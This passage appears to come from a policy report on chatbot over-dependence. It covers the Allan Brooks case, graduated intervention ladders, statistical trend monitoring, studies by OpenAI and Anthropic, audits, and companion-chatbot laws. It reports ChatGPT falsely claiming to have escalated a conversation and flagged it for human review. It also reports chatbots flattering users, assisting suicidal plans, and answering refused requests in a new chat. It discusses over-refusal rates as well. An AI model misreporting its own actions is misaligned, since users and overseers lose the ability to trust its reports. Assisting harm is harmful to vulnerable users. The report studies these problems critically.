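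Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free. Gemini could recognise the delusion because it received the whole scenario in one message, according to New York Times reporting excerpted by Longreads. ChatGPT had built it up with him piece by piece. This is only one case, but it supports using a supervisor that hasn't taken part in the conversation.

When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it made matters worse by falsely promising to "escalate this conversation internally right now", according to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). It later claimed, also falsely, to have submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither request a human review nor see whether automatic systems had flagged a conversation.

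Such false assurances are dangerous because someone who thinks help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere. Brooks was sceptical and contacted OpenAI's support team himself, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. When he objected, he got general advice about chatbots' mistakes, and a third attempt went no better.

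Adler recommends giving a chatbot an accurate list of its features, testing whether it describes them honestly, and staffing support teams properly. He acknowledges that many support workers aren't equipped to help people in crisis and that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages. A provider could start by sending any report of psychological harm directly to trained staff. OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

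Brooks is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT caused his delusions and destroyed his reputation (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*). The transcripts show what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't by themselves prove that it had these effects.

### Does crisis detection come too late?

A classifier that detects talk of suicide could have missed most of what went wrong for Brooks. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that by the time a crisis warning appears, a user may have come to rely on the chatbot, adopted a one-sided view of their problems and lost touch with other support. They think crisis-focused safeguards protect companies from liability more than they protect users from gradual harm.

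The evidence comes from 18 American adults who already used general chatbots for emotional support. All gave interviews, and eight kept diaries for four weeks. Most had begun with practical tasks and drifted into personal subjects, often without noticing. One realised this only when wondering "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Sessions in the diaries lasted from 15 minutes to four hours. A man who cut back after regularly chatting for hours described feeling "a little bit of withdrawal".

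These accounts support the claim that reliance can build well before any crisis. They can't show how often it leads to one, because the sample was small and the researchers excluded people in acute distress. Crisis detection is still necessary, since some people will reach a crisis even if a provider tries to help early, and others will already be in one when they first open the app.

Vecchione and colleagues propose limiting long emotional loops, helping users set their own stopping points, and handing over people in serious distress who rely heavily on a chatbot to other support. They also suggest "downshifts" when a conversation becomes long or repetitive, such as shorter replies that don't end with a question. This would address participants' complaints that the chatbot always had to have the last word. They haven't tested these measures or set thresholds for them.

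Acting earlier also means acting on weaker evidence, so an early response has to be gentler than a crisis procedure.

### Graduated responses

Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend basing interventions on signs that recur and build on one another. A provider could start with small changes to the chatbot's replies and reserve more intrusive measures for patterns that persist. The following ladder shows how this might work. Its thresholds are illustrative, and a provider would have to test them before using them.

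| Step | Illustrative trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sign of over-dependence on one day | The chatbot avoids encouraging the bond, and the user sees no notice |
| 2 | Signs on three days within two weeks | The chatbot asks about people in the user's life and stops ending replies with questions |
| 3 | Signs on six days within a month, and use at least double the user's earlier average | The company sends a message outside the chat, with a record of the user's hours and the option to set a limit |
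| 4 | Step 3 persists for another month, and the user describes harm such as lost sleep or cancelled plans | A trained person reviews the relevant messages and offers human support |
| Any time | Acute danger | The provider skips the ladder and starts its crisis procedure |

Waiting for signs to recur can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a detector has a 1% chance, on each day of use, of wrongly flagging someone who isn't over-dependent. If its errors are independent from day to day, about 13% of such people would receive at least one false flag in two weeks of daily use, but only about one in 3,000 would be flagged on at least three days and reach step 2. If the detector has a 30% chance each day of correctly flagging an over-dependent person, about 84% of over-dependent people would reach step 2 in the same period.

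Real errors would be less independent than this, because someone who jokingly calls the chatbot their soulmate every morning could trigger the same false alarm each time. Step 3 therefore also requires a rise in use, and step 4 requires harm. Flags should also expire, perhaps after a month without new signs, so that one difficult winter doesn't affect how the chatbot treats someone for years.

A user might cancel on their sister for the third time in a month to stay in and chat. If signs of over-dependence had appeared on only three days, the chatbot would ask about the sister without cutting the user off. If the signs continued while the user's hours of chatting doubled, the company would offer a way to cut down. A reviewer would step in only if the pattern lasted and the user kept describing harm.

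Gradual escalation can also be too slow. Brooks's three weeks would have ended before he reached step 4. A ladder therefore needs a faster route for extreme cases, such as a review after three consecutive days with more than ten hours of conversation. The first response should be a question, because some of those users would be programmers with a deadline.

Vecchione and colleagues would probably still consider a ladder insufficient, because it responds to individual users without changing the features that encourage reliance. That objection is fair. If many users reach step 2, the provider should change the chatbot for everyone instead of sending more warnings.

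### When stepping in does harm

A mistaken intervention can be much worse than an irrelevant banner. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT over several months. After OpenAI made changes, the companion began refusing to discuss subjects they had previously talked about freely, which deeply upset him. The restrictions may have prevented some harmful replies, but he still wanted the relationship and tried to recreate the companion on another platform.

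Referrals can also fail because the suggested help isn't available. Another participant couldn't pay $200 for therapy and found even an online service's reduced rate too expensive. A third had nobody to talk to and wished she did. Advice to see a therapist or call a friend would have reminded these people of what they lacked. The chatbot could first ask whether they have anyone to talk to and what they have already tried, then suggest something free and specific.

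Critics worry that replies full of referrals may put people off seeking help. This is plausible, because the people interviewed valued chatbots for not making them feel judged, and a sudden switch to a standard message could make a painful admission seem like a mistake. The user might then avoid certain words, which would also make later signs harder to detect. But the interviews are indirect evidence, since they describe barriers to care and distress at sudden changes and don't measure whether referrals make people less likely to seek help. To test this, a provider could randomly vary the wording of referrals in non-emergency cases and ask users a few weeks later whether they had contacted anyone.

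Companies already measure one kind of excessive caution, which is refusing harmless requests. Anthropic reports that its late-2025 models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. This rate doesn't show whether the models suggest helplines too readily. Anthropic's tests of longer conversations are more relevant because they check whether the model offers resources without being overbearing. Opus 4.5 behaved appropriately in 86% of those scenarios, compared with at least 98% for all three newer models on single messages that involved clear risk.

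Contacting another person carries the greatest risk of making things worse. A parent may respond with anger, and a teenager may be confiding in a chatbot because home isn't safe. Adults should be able to choose a trusted person in advance and change their mind later. A trained reviewer should consider whether contacting a parent could endanger the teenager, unless the emergency leaves no time. Everyone should know beforehand what would trigger contact and how much of the conversation the other person would see.

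## Analysing trends across all users

Trend analysis can show whether over-dependence is becoming more common among a provider's users, which the provider may not know even if it handles every alert well. It can also justify changing the chatbot for everyone, but small errors in the method can easily be mistaken for changes in users.

### From conversations to a rate

The provider first draws a random sample of conversations. Because signs of over-dependence are rare, it can add more conversations from heavy users and give them less weight in the totals. It then removes names, addresses and account details, and replaces each account with a code if it wants to follow the same people over time. A message about a custody dispute in a small town could still identify its author, so a program usually analyses the conversations and staff see only the results.

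The program can classify conversations by counting signs that the provider has already defined, or cluster similar conversations without a fixed list, which can reveal patterns that nobody thought to define. Anthropic's clustering tool, Clio, uses a language model to describe the relevant behaviour in each conversation, then groups similar descriptions and summarises each group with typical phrases instead of real quotations. Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study conversations with Claude and noticed that the summaries didn't always match the conversations behind them. Such errors are hard to catch when researchers aren't allowed to open the conversations.

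Next, the provider calculates rates per user, to measure how many people are affected, and per message, to measure how much of the traffic is affected. The rate per message can change simply because people start using the chatbot for other things. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer ChatGPT requests, so the share of other requests rose from 48.4% to 67.8%. If signs of attachment appeared only in those other requests, and at a constant rate, the rate across all requests would have risen by 40% without anyone becoming more attached. To correct for this, the provider can calculate the rate for each topic separately and combine the results using the same mix of topics every month.

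Averages can also hide a change in a small group. Suppose 1% of users show signs of attachment in 40% of their conversations, and everyone else shows them in 1%. The average is 1.39%. If the first group rises to 50% and everyone else falls to 0.9%, the average is still 1.39%. A provider should therefore also count the users whose share of such conversations is above a high threshold.

### OpenAI and MIT's analysis of ChatGPT

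OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used automated classification to study people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in late 2024. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) says the study covered nearly 40 million interactions. That figure appears to be the number of classifications, because Phang and colleagues describe roughly 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations, or about 12 per conversation.

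The 25 classifiers worked in two tiers. Five broad ones checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. If one of these flagged a conversation, the program ran the related narrower ones, which were designed to detect signs such as the user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name. This saved a lot of computing, but the program never ran the narrower classifiers on conversations that the broad ones had missed.

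For the study, the program stored only the labels, linked to an internal account code, and not the text. This protects users, but it also prevents anyone from later applying a better definition to the same conversations. Cox reports that people read some chats to improve OpenAI's models, and the protection doesn't cover those chats.

The researchers compared "power users" with a control group of randomly selected voice users. Anyone who was among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on any day counted as a power user from then on. A survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. The survey probably missed many voice users because it appeared only on the website, while voice mode had at first been available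 only on phones.

The clearest result was that emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users, who mostly spoke English, rarely or never triggered any given classifier. The classifiers found signs of emotional use regularly in the top tenth, and for a few people, in more than half of their conversations. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar concentration in their companion-app transcripts. OpenAI warns that harm to such a small group may not show up in platform-wide averages. But the researchers selected the power users for heavy voice use, so the result can't show how concentrated emotional use is among ChatGPT users in general.

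The team also fitted a trend line for each power user with at least 14 days of use. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users showed more emotional signs over time. Some lines may have fallen because people qualified as power users on an exceptionally busy day, and behaviour tends to return to normal after a peak.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 (7.35%). The study was mainly about "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, values or actions. It treated attachment and reliance as factors that might increase this risk.

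According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 150 conversations showed mild attachment, 1 in 450 to 500 moderate attachment and 1 in 1,200 severe attachment. Mild and moderate reliance were about as common as mild and moderate attachment, but severe reliance was rarer, at 1 in 2,500 conversations. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues use in their illustrations, would have about 83,000 daily conversations with severe attachment and 40,000 with severe reliance.

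These figures count conversations, not people. The study didn't link conversations by the same user, so someone who opens ten new chats a day could account for ten of them. The rates therefore can't be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, which also uses a different definition.

The clusters show that users with moderate or severe attachment most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. The vast majority were attached to Claude itself rather than to a character they had created, so a provider can't rule out attachment just because its product has no companion characters. Most users with moderate or severe reliance had some human support, but about a quarter had lost or rejected it, and suggesting that they ring a friend would be of little use to them.

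The proportions are approximate because a model estimated them from summaries of groups. The ratings are also imperfect. In a check on 50 conversations, Opus 4.5 exactly matched a person's rating 74% of the time.

### The rise between late 2024 and late 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead looked for trends in 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025. Among the factors that might increase the risk, vulnerability rose most, with moderate vulnerability reaching about 4% of rated conversations. Attachment and reliance rose more gradually, so the study is weaker evidence of growing over-dependence than its main trend might suggest.

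Rated conversations also differ from ordinary ones. In a test, the screening model kept 21.6% of 5,000 rated conversations, about three times the share it kept of ordinary conversations. So the levels in this sample can't be applied to all users, and even the trend may partly reflect changes in who gives ratings and why.

The researchers considered several explanations:

- Conversations shifted towards personal topics. This did happen, but the rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so it can't be the whole explanation.
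- Users became more comfortable disclosing problems or asking for advice.
- More vulnerable people began giving ratings.
- Better models made fewer simple mistakes, so complaints about mistakes took up less of the sample and everything else took up more.
- New models changed how people used Claude. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months instead of jumping at the release.

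Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these effects and think several probably contributed. The published ratings give a rough limit on how much the drop in complaints could explain. The share of thumbs-down ratings fell from 24.3% to 16.4%. If the missing complaints had disappeared and nothing else had changed, every other kind of conversation's share of the sample would have grown by about a tenth. Fewer complaints could therefore explain only a modest rise, unless the conversations that people praised had also changed.

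### Telling a real rise from noise

Detector errors can hide a trend. In this illustration, a chatbot has one million users, and the number who are over-dependent rises by 10% between two months, from 1,500 to 1,650. One detector is perfect. The other finds 90% of affected users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

To judge whether a rise is more than chance variation, the provider can divide it by the typical size of that variation. For counts A and B from two separate samples, this ratio, called z, is roughly (B − A) / √(A + B). Analysts often treat a z above about 2 as worth attention.

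| | Perfect detector | Imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in the first month | 1,500 | 11,335 (1,350 of them real) |
| Flags in the second month | 1,650 | about 11,469 |
| Increase | 150 | about 134 |
| Typical variation by chance | about 56 | about 151 |
| z | about 2.7 | about 0.9 |

The rise is fairly clear with the perfect detector. With the imperfect one, chance variation in the number of false alarms hides the same rise. Following the same people in both months would help, because many of the false alarms would recur and cancel out when the months are compared.

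More users also help. With five million, the imperfect detector would give a z of about 2, and for a chatbot as large as ChatGPT, chance hardly matters. But a larger sample doesn't correct for a change in the detector's errors. Suppose a new model writes more affectionately and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. That would add about 1,000 flags per million users, more than seven times as many as the real rise did. Even an increase to 1.013% would add about as many flags as the real rise.

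A provider should therefore use the same detector for every month it compares, and have people label a new sample of conversations each month to check the detector's error rates. Retesting it only on old examples could miss mistakes caused by the new model's style.

Error rates matter just as much for estimating how many people are affected. The usual correction is:

estimated share affected = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

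In the illustration, the detector flags 1.1335% of users in the first month, and the formula correctly gives 0.15%. The result would be 0.26% if the provider believed the false-alarm rate was 0.9%, and 0.04% if it believed the rate was 1.1%. A provider that publishes such an estimate should therefore publish the detector's error rates with it.

The provider also has to decide in advance how large a rise will trigger action. If it checks 20 measures every week, it makes 1,040 comparisons a year. An alarm with a 5% chance of going off when nothing has changed would produce about 52 false alarms a year. Requiring a z of at least 3 would reduce that to one or two. Very large providers also need to set a minimum rise, such as 10% after correcting for topics, because with hundreds of millions of users even a trivial change can reach a z of 3.

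When a rise passes both tests, the provider should first recheck the detector and then compare model versions. This comparison is most informative if the provider assigned users to the versions at random. If the new version is responsible, the provider can stop its rollout or bring back the old one.

### What the totals leave out

Even an accurate trend doesn't identify the people who need help, so a provider still needs to monitor individual conversations. Clio's summaries omit identifying information by design, and the OpenAI and MIT study kept no text that a clinician could read.

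Trends also can't establish whether the chatbot caused the change. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers found emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. This was probably because people who wanted emotional conversations chose to have them by voice. In the randomised trial with MIT, where participants couldn't choose between voice and text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional signs. For the power users whose emotional signs increased, the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in their lives, such as a divorce, had caused the change.

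People who leave can make a trend look better than it is. Suppose a provider makes its chatbot less warm, and 300 of its 1,500 over-dependent users move to a companion app. The provider's rate falls by 20%, although none of the 300 is better off. Some users do respond this way, including a man in the study by Vecchione and colleagues who tried to rebuild his companion on another platform. A provider could survey people who stop using its chatbot, but those most attached to a new chatbot may not reply.

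Providers also can't see effects outside the chat, such as the drop in loneliness when people in the two-week experiment stopped using AI. Surveys can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI and MIT asked people in their survey whether using ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with others. A provider could ask a new random group of users that question every three months, along with how often they see friends. The answers would be subjective but directly about the harm.

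### Who chooses what to publish

A provider usually controls the data, the definition of over-dependence and the date of publication. It may lose money or users if the figures look bad, so it has a reason to publish favourable measures and delay the others, even if nobody falsifies anything.

When OpenAI released its estimates in October 2025, Platformer hoped for new data within six months to a year that would show whether changes to the model had made the harms less common. More than a year later, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable figure for attachment, though it regularly publishes other trends. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated that October, covers topics, work use, age groups and regions up to September 2026. It includes a category for messages in which users express views or feelings without asking for anything, but no measure of dependence.

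OpenAI may have a good reason for this. It said in 2025 that its definitions were still developing, and a misleading update could be worse than none. But outsiders can't tell whether the problem has improved or worsened.

Providers also choose how to interpret usage figures. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents more frequent use as a sign that people have "deepened" their use of ChatGPT. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, frequent and growing use was typical of young adults who considered themselves dependent. Most people who use a chatbot more presumably find it useful, but a provider that reports frequency only as a success leaves out the possibility that some users are becoming dependent.

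Satisfaction can be even more misleading. Among Anthropic's rated conversations, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average where there was moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement because of the chatbot. A company that reported only overall approval could therefore show steady improvement while more users handed over their decisions.

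Some internal findings become public only through leaks. Faisal reports that an employee told The New York Times of an estimate that users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's model behaviour team had also warned that, when giving relationship advice, the chatbot could escalate users' emotions and give definite answers to questions that have none, such as whether an ex will love someone again. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working with mental health experts on a test of such advice, but did not say when the test would be ready.

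Anthropic's study shows that a company will sometimes publish an unflattering trend. The company also released its rating instructions so that other providers could apply them to their own chatbots. Still, Anthropic wrote the definitions and used its own model to rate its own product. Its main figures came from a single week in December, when holidays may affect how people use a chatbot, and it doesn't appear to have published a later figure using the same method.

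A provider can limit its own discretion by announcing what it will measure and when it will publish before it knows the results. It should report the number of affected users as well as the quality of the chatbot's replies, because better replies don't prove that fewer people are dependent. If it changes a definition, it should publish at least one period's figures under both the old and new definitions, so readers can see how much of any fall comes from the change.

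## External audits and legal duties

Even if a provider announces its measures in advance, the public still relies on what the company reports about its own product. An external audit can reduce that reliance, but how much it reveals depends on what the auditor can see. Several laws already require safeguards, mostly against suicide and self-harm, and California will soon also require some large providers to pay for audits.

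### What an auditor can see

An auditor can test the public product, study conversations that real users have agreed to share, or inspect the provider's own records and systems.

| Audit | What it can establish | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the public product | How the chatbot replied to invented users on certain dates | Effects on real people, and everything inside the company | Testers' time, accounts and computing |
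| Studying users' conversations | How the chatbot treats real people, and whether this changes over weeks | People who don't share their chats, and the reasons for the replies | Recruiting people and protecting private text |
| Inspecting records and systems | Whether safeguards were running, what the provider knew and how it responded | Harm that the provider never measured | Specialists' fees, staff time, and the provider's consent or a legal power |

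In the case of Allan Brooks, auditors would have learned something different from each level of access. Testers could have found out in May 2025 whether ChatGPT flattered people. Brooks's transcripts showed how the flattery built up over three weeks. Auditors would have needed OpenAI's records to determine whether the company was running its safety classifiers at the time and whether anyone saw the results.

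### Ratings by Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, rates chatbots by testing the public product. For its *AI Risk Assessment* of Claude, published in March 2026, testers created accounts for users aged 13 to 17, giving false ages because Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. In January and February, they tested the website and the app, using free and paid accounts, with memory on and off. One of the five areas they tested was healthy development, which includes attachment to the chatbot.

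Claude received a "moderate" risk rating overall but a "low" risk rating for its support of human connection. When a tester called it a close friend, it explained why it couldn't be one and asked whether the tester had people who could fill that role. However, its caution often didn't carry over to a new chat, a problem that testing only single conversations would have missed. When some testers disclosed signs of suicidal thoughts, Claude refused to give them information about harmful substances, but it answered in detail when they asked again in a new chat.

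In describing its method, the assessment doesn't give the number of conversations, a fixed set of cases or a measure of how closely testers agreed. Another team therefore couldn't repeat the test exactly or work out how often each fault occurs. These gaps matter more to a regulator comparing two products than to a parent who wants to know what can go wrong. The rating also goes out of date quickly. Common Sense Media had last assessed Claude 19 months earlier, and by the summer Anthropic had replaced some of the models in the new assessment.

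The organisation also has its own interests. It helped a New York state senator develop a bill on chatbots for minors. According to a California Assembly analysis, it and OpenAI also jointly proposed a California ballot measure, which they later paused. Campaigning for particular rules could lead testers to look hardest for the faults those rules address, while working with a company could make them lenient towards it. The harsh rating of ChatGPT for Teens is some evidence against leniency.

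### Companion apps and general models in a crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, repeatable test. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, at two stages of a suicidal crisis: thinking about suicide and planning it. At each stage, each person had ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots (three Character.AI characters, Replika and four general models), for a total of 960 conversations.

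GPT-5.4 then flagged replies in any of nine harmful categories, such as helping with the plan, replacing professional care or displacing human connection. The table shows how many conversations had at least five flags.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
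| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, and general models averaged 5.0. Grok, a general model, averaged 12.0, and without it the general models' average would be about 2.7. A regulator that covered only products sold as companions would therefore miss one of the worst performers.

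Recognising a crisis didn't guarantee a safe response. Grok recognised the risk in 85.0% of conversations but still did about as badly as the companion apps. Replika's average rose from 6.0 flags when users were thinking about suicide to 18.0 when they were planning it, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. An auditor who checked only whether a provider's classifier detects suicidal thoughts could approve a product that makes a crisis worse.

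The exact figures depend on GPT-5.4's grading. Six experts reviewed the category definitions, but this doesn't show that the model applied them correctly. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the category that increased most among companion apps at the planning stage. The grader also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. Even so, the grader alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 10% to 92.5%.

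The comparison is much less informative about over-dependence. Only one of the nine categories covers displacing human connection, and Liao and colleagues leave the study of dependency that builds up over longer conversations to future work.

### Four weeks of conversations with GPT-4.1

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 47,000 turns from conversations with real people. The conversations came from the collection by Hwang and colleagues that also supplied the transcripts for the taxonomy of 14 behaviours. After filtering, it included 98 donated transcripts from Character.AI and 47 from Replika. Another 386 came from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks, with memory on and minimal instructions to the model. Only the GPT-4.1 conversations can show change over time.

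The researchers wanted to estimate each chatbot's response policy, or how likely it is to give each kind of reply when the user is in a given state. A language model first sorted user messages into five states, such as inner distress, distress about an outside event and seeking help. It also sorted replies into seven kinds, including advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation and one category for boundaries, pushback and referrals.

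They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would best explain it. The method assigns a reward to each combination of user state and reply. It also estimates from the transcripts which state tends to follow each reply. Together these produce a value, Q, for giving reply *a* in state *s*, which includes the reward for that reply and the expected value of what comes next. The policy is then:

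probability of reply *a* in state *s* = exp Q(*s*, *a*) / the sum of exp Q(*s*, *b*) over all seven replies *b*

If one reply's Q is 1 higher than another's, the chatbot is about 2.7 times as likely to give it. The rewards summarise the chatbot's behaviour, but an auditor can't tell from them what the company trained for. For most purposes an auditor could just count how often each reply followed each state, which predicted new conversations almost as well. The more complex method helped mainly where there was little data.

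When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give advice or practical help, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its transcripts came from 112 different characters.

GPT-4.1's behaviour also changed from week to week. Its probability of answering inner distress with a follow-up question fell by roughly 25 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, or about 8 points a week. For distress about outside events, it fell by about 20 points over the same period. Boundaries, pushback and referrals became more common in response to inner distress, but only 8% of these replies challenged what the user had said. The mix of user states hardly changed over the four weeks, so it can't explain the trend, although people may have disclosed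 things differently within each state.

The chatbots may also have treated vulnerable users differently. People with more depression, anxiety and loneliness were 27 percentage points less likely to get a follow-up question from GPT-4.1 when they described distress about an outside event. On Replika, users with a strong bond to the chatbot got more advice about such distress. Chu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because some groups were small, and none of the comparisons passed the strictest statistical test.

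A test with fixed prompts would miss the weekly change. The tester typically sends a prepared message to a chatbot that has no history with the user, so even repeated tests measure only first-week behaviour. To detect the change, a tester would have to use the same account for weeks or replay a long history before the test message.

### Laws for users of all ages

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. To be covered, a system must remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the provider of a general assistant could argue that the assistant is exempt.

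A covered provider must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer users to crisis services. It must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (no more than once a day) and every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, whatever purpose they are sold for. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general chatbots. Providers must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

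From July 2027, providers must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, according to the National Law Review. The number will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean more distress, more users or a more sensitive detector. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) recommends that states also collect data on detection errors and the time taken to hand users over to human help, which would make such reports more useful.

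Neither law requires a provider to look for over-dependence. According to a California Legislature analysis, an early version of SB 243 would have banned reward systems that foster addictive use and required regular third-party audits. The final law includes neither provision. Oduro objects that such laws rely heavily on notices and rarely restrict the design of chatbots for adults.

By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, most due to take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require disclosure and a suicide protocol. Ten add duties towards minors, which generally include reasonable measures against both emotional dependency and features that maximise engagement. Oregon also requires providers to use clinical best practice when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving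 crisis resources.

### Stricter laws for minors

California and New York passed much more detailed laws in autumn 2026. Most duties in California's law, called Adam's Law, apply from July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), providers that allow children to use their chatbots must switch off memory and push notifications by default, and limit chats to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Providers must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child.

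These rules address over-dependence directly, though only for children. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, which could exclude a teenager who has slowly drifted away from friends. SB 243's rules for known minors also appear to end in January 2027, six months before their replacements begin.

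New York's law for minors takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits twelve kinds of feature, including flattery, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, encouragement to self-isolate, and output that suggests human emotions or a personal relationship. Providers must check ages and can't rely solely on a user's claim to be an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

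One of the prohibitions could interfere with safeguards. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's well-being or personal life that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, even for safety. Summaries like OpenAI's safety context, which help a model connect warning signs from different days, might be illegal to use with minors in New York. The ban on unprompted emotional questions could also stop a chatbot from gently asking why a teenager has stopped seeing friends. California's law avoids the memory problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety.

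Businesses also object that New York's definitions are too broad. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State warned that an earlier version of the bill would cover tutoring and language-learning tools. The final text exempts research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other topics, and it bans output that implies a professional relationship or an authority role. A chatbot that introduces itself as a child's maths tutor could break that rule, so the objection still has some force.

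### China, the European Union and federal regulators

China's rules on human-like AI services, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies, took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services offered to the Chinese public that simulate a person's personality. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency among the risks the authorities had identified. The rules place duties on providers at the design stage, limit how models may behave and make providers liable for violations. Just Security describes them as an attempt to regulate attachment directly, and argues that the United States should likewise treat emotional dependency as a risk for people of all ages.

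When China published its draft rules, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that their definition might cover only companion apps or almost every chatbot. To regulate attachment, officials must also decide how much is too much, which researchers and clinicians still dispute.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. It also bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as those due to age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. A chatbot that uses guilt to keep a lonely child from leaving might fall under this ban. But regulators would have to show that it distorted the child's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm, which is difficult when a habit develops slowly. The European Commission's research service began studying young people's use of chatbots in July 2026.

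In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the harm companion chatbots may do to children. An inquiry can gather evidence but doesn't itself require any safeguard. States can also sue under older consumer protection laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states did so in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI hurt children and deceived adults. Such cases could lead to penalties for harm to adults, which the newer laws mostly don't cover.

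The table compares the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | Who is protected | Main safeguards | Who enforces them | Over-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law, in force | All users of chatbots built to simulate a relationship | Repeated notices, crisis protocol | Attorney general | Not addressed |
| California SB 243, in force | All users of chatbots that can meet social needs | Notice, crisis protocol, later annual reports | Injured people, by suing | Only break reminders for known minors |
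| New York law for minors, from January 2027 | Minors using almost any chatbot | Twelve banned kinds of feature, age checks | Attorney general | Addresses several causes |
| California's Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Minors using chatbots that can meet social needs | Time limits, risk assessments, audits | Prosecutors and families | Bars encouraging emotional reliance |
| China's measures, in force | The public using human-like services | Design duties, limits on model behaviour | Government regulators | A named risk at any age |
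| EU AI Act, in force in stages | Everyone | Notice, ban on harmful manipulation | Mainly national authorities | Only if manipulation causes significant harm |

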